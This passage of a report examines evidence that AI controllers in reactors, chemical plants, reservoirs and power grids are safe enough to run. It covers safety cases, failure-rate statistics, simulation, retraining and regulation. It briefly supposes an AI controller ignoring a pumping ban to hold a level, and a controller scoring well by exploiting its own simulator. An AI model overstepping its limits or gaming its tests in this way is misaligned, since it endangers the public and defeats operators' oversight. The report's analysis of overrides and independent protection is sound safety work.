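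Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, also describes a shield for semi-autonomous control of the reactor. Fixed rules first narrow the list of possible actions, and a neural network forecasts the result of each one left. The software scores the forecasts, rejects any action that would break a safety constraint, and chooses the highest-scoring action that remains. Because this shield checks more than one proposal, it can find an alternative where Malik's shield would take no action. But its forecasts come from a learned model, which is harder to verify than a fixed rule.

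PUR-1 is a favourable case for AI control because it is a low-power teaching and research reactor, and shutting it down interrupts an experiment without cutting off anyone's electricity. The laboratory did not say in its announcement how long the AI was in control, how much the power varied or whether the safety system ever had to intervene. The experiment shows that a learned controller can run on a live reactor across three distant sites while independent protection can still override it. To benefit from an AI controller, a commercial power station would have to give it much more influence over the plant, and the small auxiliary rod would then no longer limit the damage it could do.

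## Evidence that an AI controller is safe enough to run

The Idaho experiment did not show how often a learned controller would fail over years of operation. A company's board, insurer or regulator will want evidence of that failure rate before the company leaves an AI controller in charge of a plant.

### The safety case

Engineers often organise such evidence in a safety case, which consists of a claim about how safe the system is, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

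For the town reservoir, the claim might be that the tank will overflow no more than once in 500 years. The argument, like the earlier fault tree, multiplies how often the AI controller keeps pumping into a full tank (at most once a year) by the chance that the float switch fails to stop the pumps (at most 1 in 500). The evidence would include the controller's operating record, tests of the switch, the time the pumps take to stop, and a survey of the heights of the switch and the tank's rim. At Taum Sauk, such a survey would have shown that the backup probes were too high.

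Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt this approach to AI. They argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it defines failure, states the conditions it covers, and is backed by evidence from the exact version in use. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable behaviour as well as bad results. An AI controller that held the reservoir at 4 metres by ignoring the evening pumping ban would have failed, even though the level was fine.

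The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

### The failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level has a range of permitted failure rates.

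| Level | Working continuously: one dangerous failure in | Working on demand: one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10 to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The hourly figures apply to functions that run all the time or that the plant needs more than once a year. The other column is for functions that the plant needs less often, like the reservoir's float switch. Even the least strict hourly target allows only one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

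Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for a flawed rule, so for software the standard prescribes design and testing methods that become stricter at each level. Many of these methods work only if an engineer can read the program and trace each requirement to the code, which is impossible with a neural network's weights. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

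### What trouble-free running proves

If the design can't be checked line by line, a company may want to rely on the controller's record. Suppose the controller fails at random, λ times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for N hours without a failure is

e^(−λN)

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

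failure rate < 3 / N

A controller that has run for 3,000 hours (about four months) without failing could still have an average failure rate as high as one per 1,000 hours, or about one every six weeks. That rate is the 95% upper confidence limit, which is about 3/N after N hours without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but the record is too short to show that. A single failure in those N hours would raise the limit to about 4.7/N.

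Showing that a controller meets SIL 1 in this way would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. A hundred plants running the same controller could collect the hours for SIL 1 in about four months. However, the formula assumes that failures are independent, and a shared flaw or a regional storm could make many of the plants fail together. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that failures in real use can be more clustered than the formula assumes.

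### Four years on a butadiene column

ENEOS Materials has one of the longest records of AI control in industry. The company purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves on one tower about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how an AI controller took over the job. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored the article.

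The team built a simulator from plant data and trained an RL policy in it. Engineers then reviewed the policy's actions and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the AI only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.

The AI set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. During the following year, the AI handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. The tower used about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says that the AI has now run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model.

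| Record | Hours without a failure | Highest failure rate it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in 2022 | 840 | One in 280 hours |
| Four years in production | About 35,000 | One in about 12,000 hours |
| Needed for SIL 1 | 300,000 | One in 100,000 hours |

Four years is a long time for a learned controller to run without trouble, but it is far too short to demonstrate even the lowest SIL for continuous operation. The 35,000 hours are calendar time and include shutdowns, when the AI had nothing to control, so the true limit on the failure rate is somewhat weaker. "Without problems related to the model" also doesn't define failure precisely, since an operator who stepped in early might have prevented a problem that nobody then recorded.

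The six months of review are mainly useful for showing how often experienced operators disagreed with the AI, but Control Global does not report that figure. The review is a weaker test of how the AI would behave alone. Operators could reject its worst recommendations, so the AI did not have to recover from its own mistakes.

### Why the column may not need a SIL

Sakura's answer to the shortfall is that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The AI works within fixed limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the AI off, so the interlocks need a safety integrity level (SIL) but the AI does not.

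IEC 61508 allows this arrangement if the company keeps the protection independent of the ordinary control system and supports any failure rate it claims for that control system with data, such as operating experience. The company can't claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, however good the record. The ENEOS record supports a claim of about one in 12,000 hours.

An AI controller that sometimes fails dangerously can still be safe enough to run if an independent interlock backs it up. If the AI fails dangerously once in 12,000 hours and the interlock fails once in 100 demands, an accident requires both failures and would happen about once in 1.2 million hours, or 137 years.

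The calculation depends on how often the AI triggers the interlocks (the demand rate). The standard's on-demand figures apply only up to one demand a year, and one failure in 12,000 hours is just within that limit. The 2022 trial alone could not have ruled out a rate as high as 31 demands a year. An AI controller that saves energy by running closer to a limit may also trigger the interlocks more often than the operators did.

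Interlocks can usually shut down a distillation tower safely, so the case for running an AI controller there can rely on them. That case is much weaker for a power grid, which has no safe resting state, so the AI's own failure rate matters more.

### Rare conditions matter more than hours

The 3/N formula gives every hour equal weight, but most hours in a plant are much alike. Suppose the reservoir's AI controller works perfectly in ordinary weather but always fails in a severe storm, which comes once in ten years on average. The chance that it runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours, without a storm and therefore without a failure is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

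It is more informative to count the difficult conditions themselves. ENEOS's AI has been through about four winters. If each winter counts as one test, four successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure chance above 53% per winter, because

(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

This way of counting is right for conditions that happen once a year, such as a restart after the annual shutdown, but it is harsh for cold weather, since a winter contains many cold days and the AI handled them all. A company would need 29 severe storms without a failure to show that the chance of failure in such a storm is below 10%, which would take 290 years at one storm a decade.

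### What simulation adds and where it misleads

Engineers can simulate 29 storms in an afternoon. They can also combine a storm with a failed gauge, a slow radio link or an outdated pumping plan, which would be too dangerous to try in a real town. If the controller fails, they can correct it and rerun the same storm.

A simulator can test only the causes of failure that somebody has put into it:

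real failure rate = rate from causes in the simulator + rate from causes left out

A million simulated hours without a failure would limit the first term to about three failures per million hours, but would not limit the second term. For example, an engineer simulating Taum Sauk would probably have included noisy level sensors but not sensors that had come loose.

Testing a controller in the simulator that trained it is especially misleading. If the simulated pumps stop in four minutes and the real ones take ten, the controller learns to rely on a quick stop and then scores well on the test for doing so. Comparing the simulator with old plant records helps, but those records come mostly from ordinary days, so agreement with them doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for storms.

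CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing in stages. Engineers start with quick, simple simulations, move on to tests that include real control hardware, and only then test in the working plant. Hardware tests are particularly good at revealing delay, because simulators often leave out the time networks and valves take to respond.

### Retraining makes old evidence expire

A safety case applies to one version of the controller. Pan, Hong and Xie treat retraining as a repair that may fix one fault and introduce another, and they recommend retesting whatever the change affects. If ENEOS had retrained its AI after two years, only the last 17,500 hours would count in full, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about one failure in 5,800 hours. Control Global does not report whether the company has retrained it.

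RLCore's RLTune is a harder case because it keeps learning from the live plant. If the policy changes every day, each version gets at most 24 hours of experience. Under the strict formula, that would only be enough to show a failure rate below one in eight hours. This is surely too pessimistic when each change is small, but nobody has a standard way to calculate how much of the old evidence still applies.

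The evidence also goes out of date when the policy is left unchanged, because the plant changes. A new supplier, a worn pump or a different product can take the controller outside the conditions its record covers. A company can reduce the problem by testing each new version on the most difficult recorded situations before using it. It can also base most of the safety case on fixed limits outside the AI, which retraining does not change.

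### Passing tests and guaranteeing limits

Language-model agents for power grids have hardly any operating record, so the case for their safety rests on tests. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, July 2026) surveys research on these agents, along with work on vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. The main weakness it identifies in grid agents is a gap between "checked feasibility and assured constraint satisfaction". Researchers check that an agent's plans are feasible in tests, but they don't prove that it can't take an unsafe step in other conditions.

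If a grid agent completes 1,000 test tasks without breaking a limit, the same formula shows that it could still break a limit in up to 0.3% of tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that could mean about one violation a week. A safety filter gives stronger assurance if its measurements and model are right, because it applies to every task, including those nobody tested.

The tests are also narrow. Al-Refai and colleagues found that most used benchmark grids, selected tasks or past records, with little testing on corrupted measurements, out-of-date network maps, failed tools or cascading outages. One study they cite tested GAIA, a language model that advises grid dispatchers. In rare events, its advice could be correct but late or not urgent enough, which a test that scored only correctness would have missed.

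The survey found that researchers working on robots and vehicles often put a safety filter under a learned planner but rarely report how often the planner proposes something unsafe. That figure would be very useful to a plant owner. An overflow might happen once in decades, but a filter might block several commands a month, so a rise in blocked commands would show that the AI was getting worse long before an accident did.

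Al-Refai and colleagues recommend graded certification, similar to that in aviation and the car industry, and separate permissions for advising, supervising and acting on equipment. An agent with good test results could then start as an adviser, without the authority to switch lines. ENEOS's AI had a similar advisory role for its first six months.

### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

The guidance from CISA and its eight partners, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary. Besides staged testing, the agencies advise owners to:

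- test AI systems for latency before using them
- watch for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data
- train operators to check the AI's output against other sensors
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI
- add the AI's possible failures to existing safety and incident procedures.

These recommendations directly address delay and misreading. On layer conflict, the agencies warn that AI can link actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure, but they give no method for checking whether an AI controller's set points conflict with another layer's commands. Their two worked examples are also less demanding than Fadhili or Drayton Valley, because they concern software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance and does not control the process.

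### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and it treats AI as high-risk if a company intends to use it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Articles 9 to 15 require its provider to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, make it keep logs, explain its limits to users, design it for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The company that uses it must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

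These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Systems in service before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that has supplied even one unit by then can keep selling the same model under the exemption. The amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which is important for controllers that keep learning. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

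It is also unclear which AI controllers the rules cover. The amended law defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the law's preamble, software meant only for optimisation or automation has no safety function. An agent that reduces chemical use at a waterworks is an optimiser, but a wrong dose could let dirty water through the filters, so the agent seems to meet only the second part of the definition.

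The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, before the law changed, favour a narrow reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under this reading the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be a company the government has designated as a critical entity. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

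The examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, show how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a water network and AI that adjusts traffic lights are both classified as high-risk. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is not, on the grounds that the link between the forecast and the harm is indirect, although the site acknowledges that forecast errors could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability. But an indirect link is typical of layer conflict, in which a bad plan does harm only after other controllers follow it.

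Companies will have to show compliance with little technical guidance. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, without an outside body. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management. The rest, originally due in April 2025, were still in development.

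### Functional-safety standards and grid rules

CISA and its partners note that most international AI standards are written for office and business computing, not industrial plants. The closest document in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It covers both AI inside a safety function and AI that controls equipment while conventional protection keeps it safe, which is the arrangement at ENEOS. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

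Grid-reliability bodies regulate how companies run the grid, whichever software they use. NERC's BAL-005-1 limits scan intervals to six seconds and requires a control centre to flag missing or invalid data for its operators. ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout deal more directly with conflicts between control layers.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Delay | Misreading | Layer conflict |
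|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance | Voluntary | Test for latency | Watch for drift and check other sensors | A general warning |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 | No specific limit | Data quality, accuracy and robustness | A general duty to withstand errors from interaction with other systems |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Response times for safety functions | Detection of faulty sensors | Independence of protection from control |
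| NERC BAL-005-1 | Binding in North America | Six-second scan limit | Flags for bad data | Not covered |
| ENTSO-E's blackout recommendations | Voluntary | Automatic reactor switching | Visible reserve margins | Checks of protection settings and schedules |

The rules written for AI cover layer conflict the least, probably because they require assessments of one system at a time, and a conflict is visible only when somebody examines two or more systems together. A company can look for conflicts with a hazard analysis that covers every layer, such as STPA, but none of the AI rules in the table requires companies to test the layers together.

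### Gartner's forecast for 2028

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), by the consultancy Gartner, predicts that this will happen by 2028 and has attracted attention as a warning of what poor evidence could lead to. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point rather than an attack.

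Gartner's announcement makes a claim and argues for it briefly, but provides none of the evidence a safety case requires. It gives no data, method or probability, and does not say how large a shutdown must be to count. It refers clients to a longer report, *Predicts 2026: Emergent Critical Risks of AI in CPS Security*.

In Gartner's example, a badly configured model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. This mechanism is credible, but the example assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. On public grids, the AI tools described earlier mostly advise, and none has the authority to disconnect a region. For the forecast to come true this way, a grid company would first have to give an AI controller that authority, or let it send commands to equipment that has it.

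Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, tests of every update on a full digital copy of the system, and a way to undo changes quickly. These precautions are sensible whether or not the forecast is right, although an override helps little if a region can lose power before an operator can activate the override.
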